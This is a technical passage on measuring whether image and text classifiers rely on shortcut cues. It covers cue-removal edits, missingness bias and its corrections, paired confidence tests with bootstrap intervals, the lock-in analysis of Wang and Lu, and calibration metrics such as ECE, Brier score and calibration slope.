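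Cooke and colleagues had two radiologists examine 800 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts. The radiologists judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, and Cooke and colleagues dropped them from the later tests.

The radiologists also found changes that the prompts had not specified. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema (fluid in the lungs) and in 35% to 50% of those with any other finding. Oedema appeared in 46% of the images that were meant to show only an enlarged heart.

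These side effects make the main result harder to interpret. In all four classifiers that Cooke and colleagues tested, adding one finding raised the predictions for others, which they take as likely evidence of shortcut learning. Two of the classifiers tended to predict oedema regardless of the finding added. Some of the edited images showed oedema, so part of that rise may be correct detection. Correct detection is a less likely explanation for the rise in hernia predictions after oedema was added, because the two findings are medically unrelated.

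Generators pick up correlations from their own training data, so they can reproduce the link that the test is meant to break. *RadEdit* (2023) limits this with masks that let the editor change one region and require it to preserve certain correlated regions elsewhere. It also shows that an automatic method for outlining a collapsed lung often marked the chest drain as well, or marked the drain instead of the lung. An editor following that outline would remove both the cue and the core feature, or only the cue when the core feature was the target.

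### Deleting and rewriting words

Jain and colleagues contrast images with text, where words are easy to remove. But removing a word can change the correct label. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation is a known shortcut cue for "contradiction". For example, "The man is not awake" follows from "The man is asleep". Deleting "not" removes the cue but also changes the correct label to "contradiction".

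*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) rewrites the text instead. A language model first writes a short piece of code for each suspected cue to test whether a text contains it. Another model, GPT-4o, then edits the text to remove the cue while keeping the relationship between the sentences the same. The code checks that the cue is gone, and a third model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. *UNMASK* then compares the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue before and after the edit.

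They applied this to two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, using ten cues from a standard inference dataset. Removing the cue reliably lowered the probability of the associated label for nine cues in BERT and six in RoBERTa. One of the cues was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of "contradiction" in the data were ten times as high when this cue was present, but removing it had no clear effect on either classifier. A strong correlation in the training data therefore does not show that a classifier uses it.

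Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else in a sentence fixed. When several cues occur in the same text, their procedure removes them together, so the measured change is an upper bound on each cue's contribution. They also ran a stricter test on a dataset of toxic online comments, removing one cue while keeping the others. All ten cues had passed the joint-removal test on that dataset, but one failed the stricter test on BERT.

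### Absence as a cue

Even a perfect edit can leave a model with misleading evidence, because the absence of a cue is also informative. Suppose that 75% of patients with a disease and 25% of those without it have a medical device visible on their X-ray. Seeing the device contributes log(0.75/0.25), or +1.10, to an ideal model's log odds for the disease. Seeing no device contributes log(0.25/0.75), or −1.10, which is evidence against the disease. Erasing the device therefore changes its contribution from +1.10 to −1.10, rather than to 0.

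For a patient whose lungs alone would justify a probability of 0.90, the ideal model gives 0.964 when the device is visible, 0.90 when the presence of a device cannot be determined, and 0.75 when the device has been cleanly erased. Erasing the device therefore lowers the probability by 0.214, more than three times the 0.064 drop when its presence cannot be determined.

| What the model can see | Log odds | Probability of disease |
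| --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs and device | 2.20 + 1.10 = 3.30 | 0.964 |
| Lungs, device status hidden | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Lungs, device erased | 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10 | 0.75 |

Both numbers are valid. Erasing the device shows how the prediction would differ for a patient without one, while hiding it shows what the device added to the other evidence. Given a clean pair of images, one with the device and one without, the averaging rule from *Explaining by Removing* recovers the prediction for the hidden case. Among patients whose lungs look like this, 70% have a device, so that prediction is 0.70 × 0.964 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.90.

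A cue's presence and absence can differ in how much evidence they provide. If 30% of patients with the disease and 1% of those without it had the device, its presence would add 3.40 to the log odds and its absence would subtract only 0.35. Erasing a rare but highly predictive cue therefore has nearly the same effect as hiding it, while erasing a cue that most patients in one class have leaves strong evidence against that class. The same reasoning applies to the edits in UNMASK, since the absence of negation in a text is also some evidence against "contradiction".

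The KL measure does not distinguish missingness bias from the effect of losing a cue the model relies on. If a model relies on the device, erasing it from every X-ray will shift the predictions towards "healthy" even when the inpainting is flawless.

### Correcting the bias with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction, MCal, that leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts only its logits. It has four steps:

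1. Run the classifier on clean inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Mask random parts of the same inputs and record the new logits, *z*.
3. Fit a matrix *W* and a vector *b* so that the adjusted logits *Wz* + *b* give a high probability to the class recorded in step 1.
4. Apply the same adjustment whenever the classifier receives a masked input.

This adjustment, called an affine map, can stretch and mix the logits and add a constant to each. If a mask adds 4 to the log odds of "healthy" on every scan, the map can subtract it. For *m* classes the map has *m*² + *m* parameters, so a two-class model needs six. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the target class. It is convex in these parameters, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each masking rate because the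 bias grows with the amount masked.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets (three image collections, two sets of exam questions and three tables of patient data). They blacked out image patches, replaced words with a placeholder and filled in table entries with averages. In many cases, MCal reduced the KL divergence more than retraining the whole model did. It also outperformed simpler ways of rescaling the logits, and it did not reduce accuracy. Retraining brought the divergence down to 0.0007 on the brain scans, but only to 0.17 and 0.15 on the two question sets. With a single map for all masking rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining, so part of its advantage comes from having separate maps.

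MCal is fitted to the classifier's own predictions on clean inputs, not to the true labels, so despite its name it doesn't calibrate confidence in the usual sense. If the clean predictions are wrong, MCal learns to reproduce the errors.

### When the correction hides the reliance

MCal treats every difference between clean and masked predictions as an error to correct. This suits its purpose of using masks to explain predictions, but in a test for shortcut cues, that difference may be what the test is meant to measure. The following argument is an inference from MCal's loss function, not a finding of Sridhar and colleagues.

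If we erase the device in the example above from X-rays that all show it, the ideal model's log odds fall by 2.20 on every image. MCal, fitted to the pairs of original and erased images, can add 2.20 back, which restores every original label and removes the drop in confidence. Because the targets are labels and not probabilities, training may even push confidence above its original level. The corrected model appears to ignore the device, although the original model used it on every image.

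When the cue favors different classes on different images, the map can't restore the information the mask hides, but it still distorts the confidence. In example B, the classifier's predictions on clean images always follow the background, and the bird agrees with the background on 74% of the images. With the background hidden, MCal would therefore fit a confidence of 0.74. The masked classifier was already calibrated, with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80, so the correction would make it underconfident.

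It is safer to fit the map on masks that never overlap the suspected cue, then apply it to images in which the cue is masked. Fitted this way, the map captures only how the classifier responds to masking itself. Sridhar and colleagues used random masks, which will cover the cue in some images.

Decker and colleagues similarly warn that arbitrary processing of a model's outputs may distort the behaviour it is meant to help explain. Their correction, ReCalX, divides all the logits by a single temperature that depends on how much of the input is masked. This can change the model's confidence but not its predicted class. They choose the temperatures using true labels, so a fall in accuracy after masking stays visible. However, ReCalX cannot undo a drift towards one class. It is also unsuitable for tests that measure calibration error on masked inputs, because it is designed to remove that error.

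### The equal-area control

A simpler way to correct for the effect of the mask itself is to place a second mask, with the same area, shape and fill, over a region that contains neither the cue nor a core feature. The resulting change in confidence is an estimate of missingness bias, which can then be subtracted from the change caused by the first mask.

Suppose a classifier for collapsed lungs gives a set of X-rays with chest drains an average log odds of 2.0. Blacking out the drain lowers the average to 0.9. Blacking out an equal area away from the drain and the collapsed lung instead lowers it to 1.6. The total effect of blacking out the drain is −1.1, of which the mask accounts for −0.4 and the drain for the remaining −0.7. The original score cancels out, so this is the same as the difference between the two masked scores, 0.9 − 1.6.

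Repeating this with several fills gives more information than any one of them. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Fill | Change with drain masked | Change with control area masked | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | −1.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Average grey | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Blur | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Inpainting | −1.5 | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Black and grey give different raw changes but the same difference, which suggests that the subtraction worked. Blur gives a smaller difference, as it would if part of the drain were still visible. Inpainting gives twice the difference because it shows a lung with no drain, and here a missing drain counts against a collapsed lung as strongly as a visible drain counts for one. Averaging the four rows would mix an incomplete removal (blur) with two kinds of complete removal (the black and grey fills, and inpainting).

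The control assumes that a mask has the same effect in both places. This is more plausible if several control positions give similar results. Another useful check is to apply the same pair of masks to X-rays without a drain, where both should give nearly the same result. If they don't, the location matters for some reason other than the drain.

The method suits small cues such as a drain or a metal token. It fails for backgrounds because masking an equal area elsewhere would cover the bird. For Waterbirds, it is better to compare several fills and to paste the birds onto new backgrounds.

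### Checking what survived

People should check whether they would still assign the same label to a sample of the edited items. The radiologists in the RoentMod study did a version of this. For UNMASK, an audit of 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label. That is a good rate, but the six faulty edits could shift the average probability by up to 0.06 if each changed the prediction completely. Ravuru and Srivastava treated effects smaller than 0.03 as no reliance, so the faulty edits matter when effects are small.

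Human inspection works less well for confirming that the cue is gone. Cooke and colleagues warn that edited X-rays may contain subtle changes that human readers can't see, and a classifier may respond to them. One remedy is to train a second classifier to tell which edited images originally had the cue. If it does better than chance on new images, a trace of the cue or the edit remains. For text, the code that defines each cue in UNMASK can be used to check whether the cue remains, but it detects only the exact pattern it describes.

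### Retraining on masked data

If masks are a problem because the classifier has never seen them, one solution is to include them in training. Jain and colleagues retrained their networks on images with half of the patches removed at random. After retraining, the ResNet kept its original predictions much longer as patches were removed. Retraining made little difference for the vision transformer with dropped tokens.

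However, the retrained network may have learned to use different features. Jain and colleagues point out that a conclusion about it might not hold for the original. This matters especially for shortcut cues, because frequently masking the background during training pushes the network to learn more about the bird, so it may rely on the background less than the original did.

If the cue is hidden in every training image, retraining measures how accurately a network can classify using the core feature without the cue. Suppose the original classifier is right on 60% of the masked images and the retrained one on 80%. The masked images then contain enough evidence for 80% accuracy, and the original's extra errors come from the mask or from its failure to learn the core feature. Retraining alone can't separate these two causes, and neither figure measures how much the original relied on the cue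 when it was visible.

The masks must also be unrelated to the label. If only X-rays with a device get a black box, the box appears on the X-rays of 75% of patients with the disease and 25% of those without it. The box then predicts the disease as well as the device did, and the retrained network can use it the same way. Placing similar boxes on X-rays without a device prevents this.

Cooke and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained a classifier on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. The new classifier relied much less on unrelated findings. But every edited image had exactly one added finding, and the classifier became too unlikely to predict a second finding when one was already present. They suggest adding several findings to the same image or recalibrating the model during training.

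Developers who have not yet built their classifier can avoid a difference between the original and retrained networks. They can mask random patches from the start of training, independently of the label, and then run the cue test on the network they intend to use.

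## Measuring the change in confidence item by item

Once every test item has a copy without the cue, the measurement takes two runs of the same classifier, one on the original *x* and one on the copy *x′*. If *c* is the class it predicts for the original, we record two changes for each item:

$$\Delta p = p_c(x') - p_c(x) \qquad\quad \Delta \ell = \ell_c(x') - \ell_c(x)$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of class *c*, and $\ell_c = \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$ is its log odds. In a two-class model with a single logit, the log odds are that logit. A negative change means the model assigns the class a lower probability without the cue.

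The change in confidence must be measured for the same class before and after the cue is removed, because the top class can change. Suppose a classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.90 for a duck on a lake and 0.10 after the lake is removed. It now predicts "landbird" with a confidence of 0.90. The probability of "waterbird" has fallen by 0.80, but subtracting one top-class confidence from the other would show no change.

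### Probability and log odds

When a cue is removed, the change in probability depends heavily on the starting point. If the logit falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. Removing the cue lowered the log odds by 2 in both cases, dividing the odds by 7.4, but the second fall in probability is thirty times the first. An analyst who looked only at probabilities would conclude that the classifier hardly used the cue on its most confident predictions.

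Log odds have the opposite weakness. Moving from a probability of 0.9999 to 0.99999 changes the log odds by 2.3, but the difference matters to almost nobody who uses the model. A test should report both measures, because log odds show how much the cue contributed and probabilities show whether a user would notice. It should also save the raw logits, since a probability stored as 1.0000 has infinite log odds.

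The nonlinear relationship between log odds and probability also biases the average change in probability. Suppose every item starts with log odds of 2, and an edit randomly raises or lowers them by 2. Half the probabilities rise from 0.88 to 0.98 and the other half fall to 0.50. The average probability drops by 0.14, although the average log odds stay at 2. A control edit, such as the equal-area mask, should produce a similar drop and so reveal the bias.

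With more than two classes, the raw logit of one class can mislead too. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a raw logit can fall by 1 without any change in the output. The log odds of a class avoid this problem because they depend only on its probability.

### What to report

In this invented example, removing the background changes the log odds of the first prediction by exactly 2 on each of six photographs:

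| Background | First prediction | Log odds | Probability | Change in probability | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | Right | 6 → 4 | 0.998 → 0.982 | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| Aligned | Right | 3 → 1 | 0.953 → 0.731 | −0.222 | −0.222 |
| Aligned | Right | 1 → −1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | −0.462 | 0 |
| Conflicting | Right | 1 → 3 | 0.731 → 0.953 | +0.222 | +0.222 |
| Conflicting | Right | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.622 → 0.924 | +0.302 | +0.302 |
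| Conflicting | Wrong | 1 → −1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | −0.462 | 0 |

The mean signed change in probability is −0.106, but mean confidence rises by 0.048 because it does not account for the two reversals. Accuracy stays at five out of six because one prediction becomes wrong and another becomes right.

The mean absolute change, 0.281, measures the size of the effect without letting rises and falls in confidence cancel out, as they did in example A. Because it can't be negative, it will be above zero even for a harmless edit, so it is meaningful only when compared with the result of a control edit.

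Aligned and conflicting items need separate averages, which here are −0.233 and +0.020. The second figure is close to zero because the conflicting group mixes predictions that followed the bird with one that followed the background. If we track confidence in the true class instead of the predicted one, the averages become −0.233 and +0.328, and the cue's effect is clear in both groups. We can also track confidence in the label that goes with the cue, as Ravuru and Srivastava did in UNMASK.

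A summary of the whole output is useful when there are many classes, because removing a cue may shift probability among the classes that the model didn't predict. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full distributions *p* and *q* before and after the edit with their midpoint *m*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The measure is 0 when the two outputs are identical and at most log 2, or about 0.69. It is 0.003 for the first photograph in the table and 0.111 for the third. It compares the two outputs for each item, and the analyst then averages the results, whereas the KL measure of missingness bias compares class shares over a whole dataset.

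### The flip rate and its baseline

The flip rate is the share of items whose predicted label changes, here two out of six. It is easy to explain, but it misses changes in confidence that don't cross the decision boundary. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of how language models react when multiple-choice options are reordered, notes that accuracy also limits the flip rate. If the correct label is the same in both versions, a flip requires at least one wrong answer, so a model that is 95% accurate on both versions can flip on at most 10% of the items. The study found only one model whose answers changed reliably more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated, so a flip rate for a model that samples its answers needs a baseline from repeated runs.

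When the cue points to a particular answer, a second baseline is needed, which is how often the model gives that answer without the cue. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) used a cue sentence before the question that attributed a wrong option to an authority. The study ran every question with and without this sentence and defined the flip rate as the share of answers naming that option with the cue minus the share without it. Language models tend to favour early options even without a cue, so the share with the cue alone would overstate the cue's effect. If a model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 12% without it, the cue accounts for 28 percentage points.

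Sampling also makes the result for a single question uncertain. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests whether explanations of a model's behaviour predict what it does, took ten answers to each question with a cue and ten without it. If the true rate is near one half, the difference between the two sets has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The study counted the cue as effective if it raised the rate of the matching answer by at least 50 points and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15, and dropped the questions in between. It then took 150 cases of each kind per model. This even split suits the study's purpose, but it can't be used to estimate how often cues work.

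Screening for cues takes less work than the paired test because it needs no edited copies. Before rewriting any text, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at training examples in which the cue was present but the correct label contradicted it, and checked whether the classifier predicted the cue's label more often on these than on examples without the cue. The two groups contain different texts, so they may also differ in other ways. The screen can therefore select cues for the paired test but cannot replace it.

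### A paired bootstrap interval

Comparing each item with its own copy also makes the estimate more precise. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in small test sets, explains that question-specific effects cancel when both results come from the same questions, provided the results are positively correlated. Suppose the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15 across images and a correlation of 0.9 between original and copy. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the mean change is 0.005, compared with 0.015 if the copies were of 200 other images.

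A paired bootstrap turns the changes into an interval without assuming that they follow a bell curve:

1. Compute the changes for every source image, including those from control masks and alternative fills.
2. Draw *n* images at random from the *n* in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each image brings all its results with it.
3. Recompute the whole summary on the drawn images. If it subtracts the effect of a control mask, do the subtraction here.
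4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

The second step, drawing whole images, is the easiest to get wrong. Treating two results from one image as independent can make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to 1.4. *SPARC* (2026), a study of matching images with text, had to specify which records came from the same image, because the standard software function could not infer it. Wang and Lu, who tested two cues in some of their images, also drew whole images. They drew within each group as well, so that every resample contained the same number of waterbirds on land, for example. Otherwise, the size of the rarest group could vary a great deal from one resample to the next.

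The bootstrap is unreliable when few predictions flip. Suppose 5 of 200 predictions flip, all from right to wrong. Only about 0.6% of the resamples contain none of the five, so the bootstrap gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.013. An exact McNemar test uses only the items that changed. If both directions were equally likely, all five would flip the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, so the test gives a p-value of 0.063. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the wording of requests affects email agents, used the exact test for its right-or-wrong outcomes for this reason. In 20 of its 114 comparisons, fewer than ten items had changed.

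This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Another network trained on the same data might rely on the cue more or less, and the only way to find out is to train several.

### Inference Dynamics: following a cue through the network

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu began with a paired test of this kind and then examined how far into the network the cue's effect can still be undone. They kept a pair only if removing the cue lowered the raw logit of the first predicted class by at least 0.5.

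Four datasets supplied the images. Besides Waterbirds, the main one was UrbanCars, which contains urban and country cars, each shown with a background and a second object. The background and the object each independently match the car type in 95% of the training images, so both match in about 90%. Spawrious shows four dog breeds in six environments, and ImageNet-9 places objects from nine broad classes on controlled backgrounds. The classifiers were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

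Before looking at any classifier output, Wang and Lu rejected faulty pairs:

- Outside the edited area, the two images could differ by at most 1 grey level out of 255 on average, or 3 where software had outlined the object.
- After background edits, a separate image network had to find the object nearly unchanged, with a similarity of at least 0.93.
- The cue had to cover at least 1% of the image, and at most 98% for a background or 40% for an object.
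- People inspected 100 pairs for each dataset and editing method. If more than 5% had a fault such as a damaged object, a visible seam or a surviving cue, Wang and Lu revised the method and repeated the inspection.

These rules apply to any paired test of confidence. The main edit is less suitable because it swaps the cue instead of removing it, replacing a Waterbirds background with one of the opposite kind. In example A, hiding the background changes the log odds by 1.39, while swapping it changes them by 2.77. More pairs will therefore pass the 0.5 threshold than if the cue were removed.

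For each remaining pair, Wang and Lu ran the network on both images and saved its internal states. They then reran the original image and, at one layer, replaced the states at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue. The rest of the network continued from there. They repeated this separately at 17 points in the ResNet and 13 in the transformer, and computed a withdrawability score for each layer *l*:

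$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{l,c}^{\text{wd}}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

Here $z_c(x)$ is the original logit of the first predicted class, $x^{\setminus q}$ is the image without cue *q*, and $z_{l,c}^{\text{wd}}$ is the logit after the replacement. Suppose the original logit is 5 and the logit without the cue is 3. If replacing the states at an early layer gives 3.2, the score is 0.9, meaning the replacement removed almost all of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 4.8, the score is 0.1. Wang and Lu call it evidence lock-in when the score stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row.

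Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of the selected Waterbirds and UrbanCars pairs, typically starting around 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's effect had usually spread beyond its original location. On the other two datasets, the rates were 84% to 89%.

The paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", refers to this replacement inside the network. By a late layer, information from the cue has already spread to other locations, so replacement at the cue's original location doesn't remove it all. When the cue is missing from the input image, the network never receives it, and the score treats the output for that image as the result of complete removal.

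Two controls support the finding. Replacing the background with another of the same kind, such as one lake with another, did not reproduce the pattern. This sham edit would also be a good control for simple confidence tests on backgrounds, where an equal-area mask would cover the object. Wang and Lu also compared opposite backgrounds with randomly chosen ones on 2,312 pairs and found a rank correlation of 0.79 between the lock-in depths.

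The transformer result is less surprising than it seems, because a vision transformer usually reads its answer from a special class token, which collects information from all the patches, and Wang and Lu never replaced that token. Replacing patches at the last layer cannot affect an answer read from that token. The ResNet has no class token, and the method replaces every one of its cells that is at least a quarter background. If the background fills most of the photograph, lock-in means that replacing most of the cells undoes at most a fifth of the cue's effect. That may be true, but a replication should check this result first.

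Wang and Lu also trained an add-on, Evidence Reset, which reconstructs the cue-free states at a layer chosen for each image. Averaged over both networks, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. One fixed layer for all images gave 91.4% and 73.9%, so choosing the layer for each image accounts for only a small part of the gain.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It measures how much of the cue's effect remains after a correction. An uncorrected classifier should score 1 by definition, but the main comparison reports 0.89 and 0.92, while two other tables report 1.00. Evidence Reset's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 93.8% in the main comparison but 85.4% in a later test that also used accurate masks. Until another group repeats the experiments, the preprint is better evidence that the method is useful than of the exact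 size or timing of lock-in.

The lock-in rates can't show how common reliance is, because Wang and Lu selected those pairs for the cue's large effect. About 51% of the acceptable pairs passed the threshold of 0.5, but 63% passed at 0.25 and 36% at 1.0. All three figures leave out images on which removing the cue raised the logit. An estimate of how common reliance is would need the change for every acceptable pair, including changes close to zero.

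### Encoding a cue without relying on it

Researchers often look for shortcut cues inside a network by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the cue from the network's internal states. If a probe can tell water from land, the network encodes the background but may not use it. Suppose the last layer holds two numbers, *a* for how much the bird looks like a waterbird and *b* for how much water there is, and the logit is 3*a* + 0*b*. A probe can recover *b* perfectly even though changing *b* never changes the output.

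Real networks show the same separation. *Representation Is Not Reliance* identified the visual patterns that carried a shortcut in a biased vision model and found that they were still clearly separable in a model trained without the bias.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests how much a language model's predictions depend on a property, such as a word's part of speech. It finds the direction in the model's internal states that encodes the property, removes the component along that direction and measures how the predictions change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the property matters for the task. Because any damage to the states could lower performance, the procedure includes two checks, described in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*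 (2025). First, the fall in performance must exceed the fall from removing the same amount of random information, a control that serves the same purpose as an equal-area mask on an image. Second, restoring the property should recover most of the performance.

Erasing a cue cleanly from the internal states is also hard, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that imperfect erasure confounds conclusions about cause. In Wang and Lu's comparison, a probe detected the cue with 92.4% accuracy before any intervention. Applying an erasure method called LEACE to the whole layer reduced this to 50.4%, which is no better than guessing, but about 27% of the cue's effect on the output distribution remained. Probe accuracy alone therefore does not show whether the model relies on the cue.

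The change in output when a cue is removed tests reliance on that cue directly, but it can miss a cue that has a substitute. For example, a classifier might predict "waterbird" with the same logit whether a photograph contains a lake, a boat or both. If a photograph contains both, removing only one leaves the logit unchanged. When two cues often occur together, the test should therefore include removing each one separately and removing both at once.

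## Measuring calibration error before and after removal

Measuring calibration requires labelled items in every condition, because it compares a classifier's confidence with whether its answers are correct. The paired test in the last section needs no labels because it compares the classifier with itself. Calibration also requires many items, because a single prediction is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.9 can only be checked against the accuracy of a group of predictions.

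In the formulas below, bin *b* holds $n_b$ of the *N* predictions, with mean confidence $c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$. Most of the numbers come from example A, where the classifier's confidence is 0.973 when bird and background match and 0.692 when they don't. In the randomised condition, each of these two groups contains half the images, and the classifier is right on 90% of the images in each.

### Expected calibration error and the signed gap

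$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b| \qquad\quad \text{signed gap} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(c_b - a_b)$$

ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps, while in the signed gap positive and negative gaps offset each other. In the randomised condition, ECE is 0.5 × 0.073 + 0.5 × 0.208 = 0.140, and the signed gap is 0.5 × 0.073 − 0.5 × 0.208 = −0.067. Whenever the signed gap is smaller in magnitude than ECE, the classifier is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. The sign convention needs checking in other papers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a positive value there means underconfidence.

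The same cancellation happens inside a bin. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 holds both of example A's confidence values and gives an ECE of 0.067. Three equal bins between 0 and 1 give the same ECE, since both values lie above two thirds. Ten bins separate the values and give the full 0.140.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the calibration error and may lower it. When they measured a recalibrated ImageNet classifier with the customary 15 bins, the error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice as high. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to any binned ECE. With ten bins, this adds 0.1 to the ECE of every condition, so the difference between conditions stays the same, but an ECE of 0.02 becomes much weaker evidence of good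 calibration.

### Maximum and classwise calibration error

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, $\max_b |a_b - c_b|$. It is 0.208 for example A in the randomised condition. It is useful where one badly calibrated range of confidence could do harm, but its value can easily depend on the bin with the fewest predictions. If a bin's only prediction is wrong and was made at 0.95 confidence, the maximum calibration error is at least 0.95, however well calibrated the other bins are.

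Classwise ECE looks at the probability of every class, including those the classifier didn't predict. For each of *K* classes, we bin all the items by their probability for that class and compare the mean probability $p_{bk}$ with the share $y_{bk}$ that belong to it:

$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_b \frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,|y_{bk} - p_{bk}|$$

Classwise ECE detects calibration errors that differ between classes. The model in the background section that was right on 90% of its waterbird predictions and 70% of its landbird predictions has an ordinary ECE of 0 and a classwise ECE of 0.10. In example A, the two measures are equal because the image background affects both classes alike. With hundreds of classes, classwise ECE becomes hard to interpret because most of the probabilities are close to zero and their tiny gaps dilute the average.

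Mixing up the two definitions can produce strange results. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, a study of shortcut cues in text classifiers, measured calibration only by ECE with equal-width bins. On SST-2, a two-class sentiment dataset, their figures for the language model BART imply an F1 score (similar to accuracy here) of about 94% and an ECE of 0.45. A classifier that is right 94% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.06 on average. So either BART's confidence was close to 0.5 on nearly every sentence, which would be odd after fine-tuning, or the calculation compared accuracy with the probability of one fixed class. Reporting BART's mean confidence would show which explanation is correct.

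### Brier score and log loss

Both of these scores judge each prediction separately, so neither needs bins. With $p_i$ as the probability of "waterbird" and $y_i$ as 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad\quad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Splitting the Brier score into its two parts does need bins:

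$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,a_b(1-a_b)}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

In example A, masking raises the Brier score from 0.075 to 0.090 by increasing only the refinement loss. The further rise to 0.114 in the randomised condition is calibration loss: 0.5 × 0.073² + 0.5 × 0.208² = 0.024. Someone who saw only the total Brier scores might well conclude that masking had damaged the classifier's calibration.

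The split into calibration loss and refinement loss is exact only if all the predictions in a bin have the same probability. Real networks seldom output the same probability twice, and Lane points out that without grouping, each bin holds one item, its accuracy is 0 or 1, the refinement loss is zero, and the entire score counts as calibration loss. Researchers should therefore report their bins with the result. They should also state which definition of the Brier score they used, because the original adds up both classes and is twice as large, at 0.150 instead of 0.075.

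Log loss follows the same pattern in example A. It rises by 0.073 from matched to masked because of lost information, and by another 0.092 from masked to randomised because of miscalibration. It penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong prediction made with 0.999 confidence has a log loss of 6.9, while the Brier score for a single item is at most 1.

This makes log loss sensitive to wrong labels, which edited test items are likely to have. Six of the 100 edited texts in the UNMASK audit were faulty. If a classifier read those six correctly with a confidence of 0.999, their outdated labels would add 0.06 to the Brier score and 0.41 to the average log loss, which is more than the whole log loss of example A in the masked condition.

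### Calibration slope and intercept

Medical researchers often fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted log odds:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. As *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* explains, a negative intercept suggests that predicted risks are too high overall, and a slope below 1 usually goes with overconfidence. (Lane's review gives the intercept the opposite sign, but a negative α in this formula puts the observed frequency below the prediction.)

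*Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries and found calibration slopes from 0.37 to 0.85. With a slope of 0.37 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 0.95 would correspond to an actual risk of 0.75, and a predicted risk of 0.05 to an actual risk of 0.25.

The slope can be misleading. In the randomised condition of Example A, it is 0.84, which suggests overconfidence, although the classifier is underconfident on average. This happens because the regression weights each image's error by its log odds. The log odds are 3.58 where the features agree and 0.81 where they disagree, so the overconfident images count more than four times as much as the underconfident ones.

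"The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration", a conference abstract by Stevens and Poppe in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, reports that 30 of 40 papers that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. A straight line also can't capture the miscalibration when a cue makes the classifier overconfident in one range and underconfident in another, which is the pattern that matters most here.

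### A measure without bins

Because ECE groups predictions into bins, a tiny change in confidence can change it sharply. Suppose a model gives every item a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time, so its ECE is 0. An edit then moves the confidence of the right predictions to 0.7501 and of the wrong ones to 0.7499, a difference no user of the model would notice. If a bin edge lies at 0.75, one bin now has an accuracy of 1 and the other an accuracy of 0, and the ECE rises to 0.375.

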